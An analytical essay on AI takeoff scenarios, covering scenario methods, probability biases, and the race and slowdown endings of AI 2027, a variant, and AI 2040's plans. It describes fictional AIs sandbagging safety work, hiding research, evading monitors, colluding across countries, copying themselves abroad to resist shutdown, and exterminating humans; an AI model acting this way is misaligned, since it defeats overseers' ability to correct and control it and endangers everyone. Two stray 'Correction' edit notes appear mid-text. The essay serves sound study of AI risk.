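# Alternative endings in AI takeoff scenarios, and what it means when scenarios agree

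## What a takeoff scenario is and what its ending claims

A scenario exercise is an attempt to work out, in concrete steps, how the future could unfold. Some people write scenarios as stories, others play them as games, and others build several futures and compare them. Armies and companies have long planned this way. In the last few years, AI researchers, think tanks and governments have started using the method to explore what happens if AI systems match and then exceed human ability, a question with no close precedent.

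Much of this work concerns a takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level at AI research to far beyond human ability. The idea is that an AI able to do AI research helps build its own successors faster, so progress that would take human researchers years could fit into months. The takeoff ends in superintelligence, AI much better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task. Nobody knows how long a takeoff would last. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) fitted most of it into a single year in their widely read scenario, *AI 2027*, and thought a pace up to about five times slower or faster was plausible.

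Whether a takeoff ends well depends largely on whether the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train a modern AI system as a large neural network and then watch what it does, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. A company can write down the goals and rules it wants and train the system on them, but *AI 2027* stresses that the company can't check whether the training worked. It can only observe that the system seems to have followed the rules so far. A misaligned AI that was good enough at recognising tests might pass all of them.

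### The forms these exercises take

*AI 2027* is a predictive scenario. It describes what its authors thought likely, and their stated goal was predictive accuracy. A prescriptive scenario describes what its authors think should be done and what would follow. The AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, published one in July 2026. In that scenario, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". Events can prove a prediction wrong, but a recommendation isn't shown to be bad just because governments ignore it. A prescriptive scenario still contains a conditional forecast, which is wrong if people follow the recommendation and the promised results don't come.

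In a tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies and AI systems, and the ending depends on their moves instead of being written in advance. One example is Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI. The forms also influence one another. *AI 2027*, a written story, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises.

The remaining form is a set of contrasting futures. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, and the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) each describe five. Policymakers are meant to test their assumptions against them. Writers of such sets often choose a few uncertain features of the world and give each a handful of possible values. Convergence Analysis, a research group that has reviewed the methods, combines three timelines for human-level AI with three levels of difficulty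 for making AI safe, which gives nine futures.

The number of possible combinations grows quickly as features are added. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that used 14 such features with a total of 47 values, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. Kilian's team asked experts for a forecast on each feature, then used a computational method to find the four scenarios that best fitted the clusters in the experts' answers. Convergence Analysis points out that these scenarios are only as reliable as the experts' forecasts.

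### Openings, branch points and endings

A branching scenario has a shared opening, which is the part of the story common to all its endings, and a branch point, where the story splits. An ending is a class of final outcomes, such as AI takeover or a verified treaty, and many different sequences of events can lead to it. The second, more hopeful branch of *AI 2027* was written after the first ending was finished, "starting from roughly the same premises". How similar the premises are depends on what the story splits on.

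A scenario can split on a decision, such as whether a company's board votes to pause training or continue. Everything before the vote is the same in both branches, including the facts that nobody in the room knows. It can also split on a chance event, such as whether guards catch a spy with a stolen copy of the AI. Here too, everything before the split is the same in both branches. Or it can split on a hidden fact, which is already true or false when the characters reach the branch point, though they don't know which. The obvious example is whether the AI they have trained is misaligned. Another is how hard a misaligned AI would be to fix.

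Two endings that differ over a hidden fact start from different worlds that look alike to the people in them. In one, for example, the AI was misaligned from the day training finished, and in the other it never was. The opening reads the same for both only because the author describes what the characters can see.

This causes real trouble when an author changes a decision and a hidden fact together. Take a company that can race ahead or slow down, with an AI that may or may not be misaligned:

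| | The AI is not misaligned | The AI is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| The company races | It gets away with it | AI takeover |
| The company slows down | It loses some time | It may find the problem and fix it |

A scenario with two endings fills two of these four cells. If the author picks the top right and the bottom left, slowing down appears to have saved everyone, even though the slowdown branch had no danger to avert. Readers can see the effect of the decision only by comparing two cells in the same column, where the hidden fact is the same.

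The probabilities also mean different things. The probability of a decision is an estimate of how people will behave, so a good argument might change it. When a scenario depends on a hidden fact, the probability reflects ignorance of something that is already the case, which testing might reveal but a vote cannot change. Anthropic, an AI developer, has based a small set of scenarios solely on one hidden fact, how hard AI safety turns out to be. According to Convergence Analysis, the company distinguishes optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases and asks what the same research programme would achieve in each.

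The line between a decision and a hidden fact isn't perfectly sharp. Whether an AI is misaligned depends partly on how its developers trained it, so if the author moves the branch point back to the choice of training method, the hidden fact becomes a consequence of a decision. Convergence Analysis similarly notes that one actor may be able to change what another must take as given.

### A path and its ending have different probabilities

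Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that the earlier ones did. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. With twenty such steps, it is about 1%. The steps need not be independent, since each 80% already takes the earlier steps into account. A scenario can therefore be likely at every step but unlikely as a whole. This applies to any long scenario, including *AI 2027*, which describes itself as one of many possible futures.

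The ending can be more likely than the written path, because other paths may also lead to it. How much more likely depends on those unwritten paths. The written path has a probability of 11%, so there is an 89% chance that history departs from it somewhere. If half of those departures still reach the same ending, the ending has a probability of 11% plus half of 89%, or roughly 55%. If only one in ten does, the probability is about 20%.

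Endings also differ in how many ways they can come about. A ten-step plan with an 11% chance of success has only one way to succeed, because every step must work, but it can fail at any of the ten. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) warned that people who judge probability by building scenarios will tend to overestimate such a plan's chance of success. A sequence of likely steps makes a better story than a failure that could happen in many unlikely ways, even when the two are equally probable. This bias is a particular risk for people who write prescriptive scenarios, though a plan with fallbacks is more likely to succeed than multiplying the probabilities of its steps suggests, because each fallback adds another way to succeed.

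For the same reason, exercises can only usefully agree about classes of outcome. No two authors will independently write the same ten steps. Convergence therefore means agreement on a stated feature of the outcome, for instance that some government ends up inspecting data centres. The class has to be narrow enough to exclude something. Governments "get involved" in nearly any exercise that includes them, so agreement on that is close to worthless. It also helps to fix the feature before comparing the exercises, because almost any two stories can match if the wording is loose enough.

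### How detail changes judged probability

People are bad at this arithmetic in a way that matters for scenarios. Under the conjunction rule, two things together can't be more probable than either one alone, so P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Tversky and Kahneman gave 142 undergraduates a sketch of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second.

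Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To test this, the two psychologists asked another 119 people to rate each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives less reason to read it that way. Even so, 82% rated the combination higher. Training in statistics helped a good deal. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on the rating scale.

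Their experiments on forecasts are more relevant to scenarios. In April 1982 they asked 245 students to estimate the probabilities of events in the following year. Half of the students were given a massive flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and the other half were given a California earthquake that causes a flood with the same death toll. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood.

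That July they put similar questions to 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated a 0.14% probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The other group estimated a 0.47% probability, more than three times as high, of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. Each participant saw only one version, so, as the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* observes, nobody can have read the suspension alone as "suspension but no invasion".

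In another pair of questions, the psychologists asked students about a man picked at random from a health survey. 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the psychologists gave the age to a second, unrelated man, errors fell to 29%. So the link between age and heart attacks caused many of the errors, and a scenario consists largely of links like that one.

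These results prove that people's judgments are inconsistent, but not which judgment is wrong. The students who read only about a flood may have guessed too low because they didn't think of an earthquake, in which case the longer version helped its readers by mentioning one.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades scoring political experts' forecasts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes having experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and about the Japanese economy, and comparing their probabilities before and after. The economist Bryan Caplan summarises the results in *Mind Wide Open* (2006). Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%, as they must for outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility. Afterwards, the average expert's total for Canada was 158%, because the probability of every outcome had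 risen.

According to Steve LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book, the effect was stronger for experts than for non-specialists, and stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stay as they are. It grew with more detail and was strongest among the open-minded experts Tetlock calls foxes, who otherwise did better in his study than the more doctrinaire experts he calls hedgehogs. When Tetlock confronted them with the contradiction, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original numbers, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had formed during the exercise, which meant scaling all their probabilities down to add up to 100%. If the probabilities had totalled 158%, for example, an outcome at 40% would drop to about 25%.

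Caplan reports that the experts in the exercise raised their probabilities for things that then did not happen, rather than giving neglected possibilities their proper weight. LeCompte calls the evidence on accuracy limited, and two countries are a small sample. That is too little for a firm conclusion, but it gives some reason to doubt takeoff scenarios, which are long, detailed and entirely about change.

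[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "Still, the direction is uncomfortable for takeoff scenarios, which are long, detailed and entirely about change."]

Nor does a second ending cure the problem. Tetlock's experts thought through several outcomes and came to believe more in all of them.

Training can reduce some of this. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that less than an hour of instruction against common biases improved forecasters' accuracy by 6 to 11% across a four-year series of tournaments. We don't know whether it would help as much for people who have just finished a long and gripping story. Scoblic and Tetlock (2021), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, still see a use for scenarios, but propose pairing them with explicit judgments of how likely each one is, which would make it easy to spot probabilities that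 add up to 158%.

### The case for writing scenarios anyway

Plain forecasting has struggled with AI too, which is part of the case for using scenarios. Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance, and another in which AI experts and practised forecasters argued for months about extinction risk without reaching agreement. Some uses of a scenario also don't require an agreed probability. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that defence planners prepare for a contingency without waiting for consensus on its odds. A scenario used this way has to be plausible and serious, and one with an 11% probability can be both.

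The stronger argument, to my mind the one that survives Tetlock's results, concerns concreteness.

[Correction: delete "to my mind" from the sentence above.]

An essayist can write "the two countries sign a treaty" and move on, but someone writing a month-by-month story has to work out who watches the data centres and what happens to a country that cheats. *AI 2027* reports that writing out the whole picture brought up questions and connections that had been missed. It also acknowledges great uncertainty about what goals an early human-level AI would have, but chooses a specific hypothesis because the story needed one.

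Readers can also check whether events contradict a specific claim, which they can't do with a vague warning. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario in August 2021. His team says it got many things wrong but foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. The team is assessing its own work, but anyone can check that assessment.

Critics gain the most from a scenario written as definite steps. If there are ten, a critic can accept six, reject the seventh and explain why, so both sides know what they disagree about. *AI 2027* invited this kind of response and planned prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Rejecting the seventh step rules out only the path as written. To show that the ending is much less likely, the critic also has to show that the other paths to it depend on the same step.

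## How AI 2027 reaches two endings from one opening

*AI 2027* splits into two endings in October 2027, when a committee votes on whether a company should keep using its most capable AI. Some of the company's researchers believe the AI is working against them. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and humanity is extinct less than three years later. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down, a result that would need only two members to switch sides, and people end up settling the solar system.

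AI 2027 keeps the facts the same in both endings up to the vote. After that it has to make many more assumptions, and the hopeful ending needs more of them to go well, so the two endings are not a controlled comparison in which only the vote differs.

### The opening and the vote

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its fictional Chinese competitor. OpenBrain builds AIs that are good at AI research and uses each one to help build the next. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI assistants. In February 2027 China steals one of its models, Agent-2. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which writes code better than any human, and in September it has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. About 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at some 50 times human thinking speed, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic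 progress every week.

Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and the small part meant to teach honesty could only reward honesty that the training process could check. *AI 2027* describes Agent-4 as an AI that likes making research progress, treats everything else as an annoying constraint, and plans to build a successor loyal to itself. Researchers notice that its work on some safety problems improves when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been holding back. Tools that scan its internal activity also pick up thoughts about deception and takeover at odd moments, but these tools sometimes raise false alarms, so the evidence is circumstantial.

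The researchers write a memo, a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the project now depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of AI takeover. Their opponents reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. Slowing down would give away the lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably by military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty. As a compromise, the company's CEO suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and monitoring it more closely while work continues at almost full speed.

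According to the AI Futures Project's summary of the scenario, the company and defence officials who vote stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down. Losing the lead looks close to certain in that case, and they would bear that loss themselves. If the memo is right, they stand to lose much more by continuing, but that loss is uncertain and everyone on Earth would share it.

The two endings split on a decision rather than a hidden fact, since Agent-4 is misaligned whichever way the committee votes. No new evidence explains the different result. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the committee members' own fears, but the shared opening already contains plenty of both.

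### The race ending

After voting to continue, OpenBrain changes some of Agent-4's written rules and retrains it a little, which removes the warning signs without fixing the problem. Agent-4 now behaves more cautiously and designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027. The older AIs that are supposed to monitor Agent-5 are either too weak to follow what it does or, in Agent-4's case, on its side.

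DeepCent is now three months behind. China's leader fears what a large American lead would mean for his government, and his safety researchers have also made him afraid of misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. Most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he sides with them.

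Agent-5 gains power mainly by being useful. It advises members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, and within months many of them can hardly work without it. The AI Futures Project says this part of the story doesn't depend on superhuman persuasion, and would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In the story, December 2027, only two months after the vote, is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of keeping control.

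In 2028 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned but with somewhat different goals, secretly agree to support each other against the humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both countries respond by setting up special economic zones where AIs direct the construction of factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. A peace treaty ends the arms race in 2029. Diseases and poverty disappear, and since nothing terrible happens, most people conclude that the alignment problem (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intended) was solved. The AI in charge delays its betrayal because gathering more power first makes it more certain to succeed. In mid-2030, when the remaining humans get in the way of its expansion, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

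### The slowdown ending

After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running at first but cuts off the shared memory that its copies use to coordinate. It also brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much expertise. The larger team questions isolated copies of Agent-4 about their past research, gets contradictory answers, and works out that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries to make the next AI loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down.

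The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English that people can read, which slows it down a lot. It makes AI research 20 times faster, whereas Agent-4 could make it 70 times faster. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training was much the same, but it can't do much plotting without someone noticing. The researchers use it to try out many training methods and read its reasoning to see what each method did. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is aligned. Each AI then helps people check the next, more capable one.

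In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028 with Safer-4, about four months later than in the race ending. By then AIs have written most of the safety evidence and tests. Some human researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is close behind.

OpenBrain gave up its lead to rebuild its AI. To restore that lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry, to shut down the five leading rival American projects and sell OpenBrain most of their compute (the hardware for training and running AI). This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. China wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but agree on none of them. In February 2028 Safer-3 lays out the President's options,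 including a compromise with China, and he chooses to try to win outright.

He gets most of what he wanted. A treaty in July 2028 ends the danger of war, and around 2030 the Chinese government falls in a bloodless coup that the AIs on both sides had planned for years. Countries join a world government that has United Nations branding but is obviously controlled by the United States. The AIs answer to the Oversight Committee, which by now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

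The committee keeps the 2028 election mostly fair, but nobody could force it to. The AI Futures Project leaves open whether the committee eventually hands its power to democratic institutions or keeps it. The group considers both plausible and thinks the committee could probably keep its power indefinitely if it chose to. The summary's heading for this part of the ending is "OpenBrain Committee takeover". The choice between the two endings is therefore between extinction and a possibly permanent concentration of power. The group's later recommendation, *AI 2040*, would instead spread power across more companies and countries, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

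These are the main assumptions that the authors add after the vote:

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4's reaction | It hides its aims better and builds a loyal successor | It mostly sticks to its tasks until OpenBrain shuts it down |
| Work on alignment | Quick repairs fail | A larger team has an aligned AI in about three months |
| China's lag | Grows from two months to three | Falls to nothing, then grows again because America has more compute |
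| China's AI | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| China's government | Offers a pause, which America refuses | Considers war but doesn't start one |
| Power at the end | An AI that serves two misaligned AIs | A small committee, through an AI that obeys it |

The two endings are more alike in the last row than they look. In their notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland use C. S. Lewis's term "Conditioners" for whoever gets to shape all later generations as they please. The Conditioners are Agent-4 and its Chinese counterparts in the race ending, and the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending.

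### Both endings contain a US–China treaty

In both endings, human diplomacy fails in late 2027, and AIs design a treaty in 2028 or 2029. Consensus-1, a successor that the two sides' superintelligences build together, enforces it. America and China replace their old AIs with Consensus-1 while each checks that the other is doing the same. In the slowdown ending, they also install new chips that can run only Consensus-1. They don't have to find every old chip, because once most of the chips in both countries run Consensus-1, a government that broke the treaty would have to fight the AI running its own infrastructure.

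In the race ending, America and China sign a treaty to replace the AIs on their chips with Consensus-1 under international monitoring. An inspector could truthfully certify the replacement, but the treaty is still a sham because the two misaligned AIs being replaced gave Consensus-1 goals that are a compromise between their own.

The scenario's discussion of treaties explains how this can happen. If a developer can make a superintelligence follow written rules, it can also make one follow a treaty. Humans in the race ending never learn how to do this, but the AIs can, since Agent-4 has already built a successor that serves it. A treaty that relies on a superintelligent enforcer will serve whoever knows how to align one, which in this ending means the AIs.

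In the slowdown ending, only the Chinese government is deceived under the same arrangement. The Chinese AI secretly offers to betray China in return for some of the resources of space. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while the Chinese AI tells Beijing only about a mutually acceptable peace. Consensus-1 enforces the secret bargain along with the public treaty. In both endings, a government can rely on what its AI tells it about the treaty only if that AI is aligned, and in the race ending neither government's AI is aligned.

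Treating a verified treaty as a good outcome would therefore be a mistake. A reader who stopped at 2029 in the race ending would count it as a success, because the arms race is over and the inspections have been passed. It would be more informative to ask who designed the enforcer, whether people can check its goals independently, and whether they can still replace it.

In December 2027 of the slowdown ending, the authors also discuss other kinds of enforcement: intelligence gathering, switching off AI chips under inspection, tamper-resistant hardware that reports what a chip is doing, and AI-powered lie detection. They consider switching off the chips the most reliable because it is simple, but it is very expensive, and over time it favours whichever side is better at hiding chips. Neither government adopts any of these methods as part of a deal. The authors see this as mainly a political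 failure, since neither side wants to be seen giving in.

### Why the endings carry different weight as forecasts

*AI 2027* reaches its race ending by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. The writers weren't aiming at any particular ending, and according to the April 2025 edition they scrapped it and started over many times before they had a version they found plausible. They wrote the slowdown ending afterwards, looking for what would most likely lead from the same branch point to humans staying in control. Kokotajlo and Lifland say this was harder overall, because they needed a good outcome from "a rather difficult situation".

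A writer who works forward without a target is estimating what is likely, while a writer who starts from a good outcome and looks for the most likely way to reach it is estimating what success would look like. The second estimate reveals very little about how often success would happen. For example, a vote to slow down might lead to human control eight times in ten, or only once in ten. The path in the story could be the most likely successful one in either case, so the text could be exactly the same.

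*AI 2027* gives no probability for either ending or for the vote, so readers can't tell which of these cases the authors had in mind. The authors do say they think slowing down is the better choice, so they must expect it to help at least somewhat. They call the slowdown ending their best guess at how the world could "successfully muddle through", with luck and with virtuous people winning power struggles, but they don't recommend it as a plan. They wrote it partly to get more optimistic people, including those at AI companies, to write down what they think success looks like.

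One weakness of the forward method is that it takes the likeliest step each time, so the finished story doesn't show which steps were close calls. In the shared opening, researchers catch Agent-4 scheming. Kokotajlo and Lifland think it "very plausible" that such scheming would go unnoticed, since Agent-4 is already somewhat better than humans at the relevant work and a real company might put less effort into looking than the one in the story. If nobody notices, there is no memo and no vote, and the company continues by default. The race ending can therefore happen without anyone choosing to race, while the slowdown ending, as written, requires researchers to catch Agent-4 first.

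### Same premises, different choice

AI 2027 claims that both branches start from roughly the same premises, and this holds up well for the facts on the day of the vote. Agent-4 has the same goals in both branches, and China is the same distance behind. Even after the vote, the branches share an important premise, that quick fixes for misalignment fail. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent suspects that its own AI is misaligned, picks a quick fix that doesn't reduce performance much, and ends up with an AI that betrays it. Roughly the same thing happens to OpenBrain in the race ending.

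Other premises matter much more in one branch than in the other. The difficulty of alignment is one of them. It is a hidden fact, and it could take three broad values:

| How hard alignment is | If OpenBrain races | If OpenBrain slows down for a few months |
|---|---|---|
| Quick repairs are enough | Humans keep control | Humans keep control |
| Quick repairs fail, but a few months of serious work succeeds | AI takeover | Humans keep control |
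| A few months is not enough | AI takeover | AI takeover |

Both endings of *AI 2027* are consistent with the middle row, so they don't contradict each other. But only the race ending would also happen in the bottom row. The vote decides the outcome only if the difficulty falls in the middle. *AI 2027* describes its slowdown ending as making "optimistic technical alignment assumptions", which implies that the real difficulty may not be in the middle row. Someone who puts most of their probability on the bottom row would want a far longer delay than the one in the story.

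Kokotajlo and Lifland report that most of the AI company staff they have spoken to disagree in the opposite direction and don't expect to need a slowdown at all. They argue that most of the companies are aiming for something like the race ending and assume that the AI won't be misaligned in the first place. That assumption would change the opening that the two endings share, and *AI 2027* doesn't include an ending for that case.

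A second premise concerns what Agent-4 does when cornered. In the opening, it doesn't try to escape from its datacentre. AI 2027 explains that as long as Agent-4 appears aligned, OpenBrain will keep trusting it with more, including the design of its successor. That is a good reason not to escape in the race ending, but it stops applying in the slowdown ending once the committee votes, because Agent-4 has lost much of that trust and may soon lose everything else. Yet Agent-4 mostly keeps doing its assigned work until OpenBrain shuts it down. OpenBrain even lets it help train Safer-1, because the company thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control.

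Kokotajlo and Lifland think escape is possible but not the AI's most likely course, because someone would probably notice eventually. They acknowledge that they could be wrong, since an AI might find it hard to make a successor loyal to itself, might expect only mild consequences if caught, and would be freer to act outside the datacentre. They don't say whether a vote to slow down would change their assessment. I expect it would change a lot, because an AI facing shutdown has much less to lose.

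The third premise is about how people with power behave. Who sits on the Oversight Committee after 2027 matters enormously in the slowdown ending but hardly at all in the race ending, where the AI soon has the real power. In the slowdown ending, some members fantasise about taking over the world, but nobody acts on it. Rival companies accept the loss of their projects in return for a place in the merged one. China has prepared to invade Taiwan but holds back. The race ending doesn't depend on any of this. Each of these things could easily be true, but the hopeful slowdown ending needs all of them to be.

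The two endings share the same premises up to the vote, but the slowdown ending depends on several more after it. A reader who accepts the whole opening can reasonably think slowing down was the right vote and still expect a slowdown to end badly most of the time.

### A variant with closer rivals and an AI that resists

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is one alternative to *AI 2027*. Its author worked with the team, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose what happens. In this scenario, OpenBrain has two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, that are only one month behind it at the start of 2027, and Agent-4 doesn't accept being shut down.

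The author describes these as the two main independent variables and deliberately leaves the timing of AI progress unchanged. But three smaller inputs also change. Alignment is slightly easier, the American government reacts somewhat more competently, and AI persuasion plays a larger role. The first two make a good outcome more likely regardless of the number of rivals, so we can't tell from the variant how much of the difference in its ending comes from competition or resistance.

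Close competition does both harm and good in the story. Pressure to release products leads to a fatal accident in a hospital, and the backlash makes NeuroMorph spend more on safety. The competing companies also develop different AIs, and Elaris, which values its reputation for reliability, ends up with an aligned one called Elara-3. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other. The results are ambiguous, but the President judges that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. He later has most of OpenBrain's compute sold to Elaris.

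The second change matters here. Agent-4 has already sent a copy of itself to China, where it allies with the leading Chinese AI. It then spreads to more than a dozen governments willing to run it, including those of Russia, Iran, India and Brazil. America offers other countries a share of its compute if they accept inspections, and gives its closest allies limited votes on the Oversight Committee. By December 2027 Iran has attacked an American company's datacentre in the Gulf, and Russia and China are threatening nuclear war.

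The two misaligned AIs estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over successfully. Instead, they offer Elara-3 a deal under which they would leave Earth alone and take three-quarters of outer space. The White House agrees, and the other governments sign what they believe is an ordinary arms control treaty.

Unlike in *AI 2027*, people enforce the first stage of this treaty. They shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute, cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so nobody can train AI on them, and station inspectors from several countries in the datacentres that stay open. These measures nearly wreck the economy. During 2028, better monitoring hardware and then new chips replace the shutdown, and by the end of the year Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips. The author notes that the early measures work only because people had invested in them beforehand.

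From there the variant ends much like the slowdown ending. AIs strike a bargain without involving most governments, Consensus-1 enforces it, the Chinese government falls, and America leads a world government. Humanity survives and can expect a quarter of the universe's resources, whereas the slowdown ending left most of the resources to the American side. The variant took a very different route to this point, and its author was surprised by how similar the endings were.

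One argument for why they might be similar is that each side would prefer a deal to a war but would break the deal if it became strong enough, so both need something to hold them to it. Inspections and shutdowns can do this for a while, at great cost. A new AI more powerful than either side can do it for longer, much as people accept a government stronger than themselves because it stops their neighbours from robbing them. If this is right, something like Consensus-1 would appear in many futures with rival superintelligences.

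The author also gives a less flattering explanation, a lack of imagination, and admits taking the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. Two other drafts, one without Consensus-1 and one in which it protected the interests of many nations, ran into problems. The author also finds it plausible that the deal would collapse into world war and an attempted takeover, couldn't say whether collapse or success was more likely, and wrote the version where the deal holds largely because it was easier to model. The happy part of the ending was therefore chosen partly for convenience, and I wouldn't count it as evidence that resistance by Agent-4 is survivable.

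Another objection, from a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog, is that the variant is too optimistic in assuming humans would still be in charge once Consensus-1 is running. The White House does get a real decision and a truthful account of the terms, but it decides on Elara-3's advice, and the three AIs design Consensus-1. Americans keep control because Elara-3 happens to be aligned and Consensus-1 happens to work as its designers intended. Even the misaligned AIs are only fairly certain that Consensus-1 will work as intended.

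## How AI 2040 turns policy choices into endings

*AI 2040: Plan A* describes the future that the AI Futures Project recommends, whereas the project never recommended the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. In Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and keep it for about a decade. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders along the way, so nobody ends up with the only superintelligence.

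AI 2040 forecasts what would follow if governments adopted its plan. This forecast is harder to test than it sounds because that condition combines many assumptions.

### A forecast with America's choices fixed

*AI 2027* followed both results of a vote that could plausibly have gone either way, whereas *AI 2040* assumes the choice. Scott Alexander, who co-authored *AI 2027* and wrote a little of *AI 2040*, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the new scenario has America make only good decisions, while every other country behaves realistically and tries to thwart America when that serves its interests. The group has not officially endorsed his account.

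A forecast with branches needs a probability for each branch, but recommending a plan requires comparing what happens with and without it. That comparison can favour a plan that hardly anyone expects governments to adopt.

However, America has to keep making good decisions long after it signs the deal, while AIs take most white-collar jobs and the economy grows faster than any economy ever has. Alexander accepts that readers may wonder where the political will comes from. In the scenario, it comes from AI forecasting tools becoming so trustworthy that voters and politicians rely on them.

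The forecast in *AI 2040* is therefore conditional on roughly eleven years of good American government. If a real president signed the deal and a successor wrecked it, a bad result wouldn't contradict the forecast, because its condition would have failed. Critics can still test its claims about how other countries and the technology would behave, and most of the useful disagreement is about those claims.

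### The five plans

*AI 2040* compares Plan A with four other US responses to superintelligence, labeled B, C, D and S. Plan D is to keep racing, which in the scenario would produce superintelligence in 2030. The AI Futures Project expects humans to lose control in that case. If the companies somehow aligned their AIs, a tiny group or even one person would control the world's only superintelligences for some months and could use them to take over. These are the dangers behind the two endings of *AI 2027*.

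Plans B and C lie between racing and a deal. Roughly, in Plan B the American government tries to hold China back instead of reaching an agreement with it, and in Plan C a leading company uses its lead to work on safety, without much government help. Both plans require someone to have a lead and be willing to give it up. The group doubts that the winner of the race will have much of a lead, or will slow down alone to reduce the risk.

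Plan S is a halt to all frontier AI progress, intended to last at least a few years. *Plan A: Suggestions for Further Work* (Larsen, 2026) lists several conditions that could end the halt, such as progress on alignment, reliable lie detectors or a way to make humans more intelligent.

A halt is simpler than Plan A and so harder to get wrong. Under Plan A, AIs keep getting more capable, and the people in charge could misjudge how fast is safe. But if a halt collapses after three years, the world has gained three years but little useful research from its AIs. Plan A would have produced more research in the same time. Its supporters also hope that more capable AIs would invent ways to keep the deal stable. Those AIs might destabilise it instead, so it is unclear which deal would last longer.

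The five plans don't cover every option. Larsen names other ideas that might compete with Plan A, including a single international project to develop frontier AI and treaties that limit each country's stock of AI chips.

### How Plan A works

By the late 2020s, American officials in the scenario think AI is getting out of hand, but they fear that China would overtake the United States if it slowed down alone. The President proposes joint regulation. China accepts because it has similar fears about AI and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

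Neither side trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, all within reach of one government or the other. The governments allow sales only to licensed customers and send inspectors to check. They find existing chips by looking for giant data centres, which are hard to hide, and by following sales records. Alexander reports that the group expects these methods to find 98.5% of those chips.

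The chips then go to declared data centres that the other country can inspect. Equipment there shows both governments what the chips are doing. Alexander estimates that getting this equipment ready would take one to two years. Rodriguez and Cox, in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial hardware cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the cost of each new data centre. Each country regulates its own companies, with no global regulator, and the other countries can check what those companies are doing.

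The deal also requires what the group calls total research transparency. Data centres that train frontier AI publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Data centres that only serve customers stay private. Each training centre would also have to prove that it runs the code it claims to, as Alexander explains in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Publishing the research lets outsiders look for dangers and other companies catch up.

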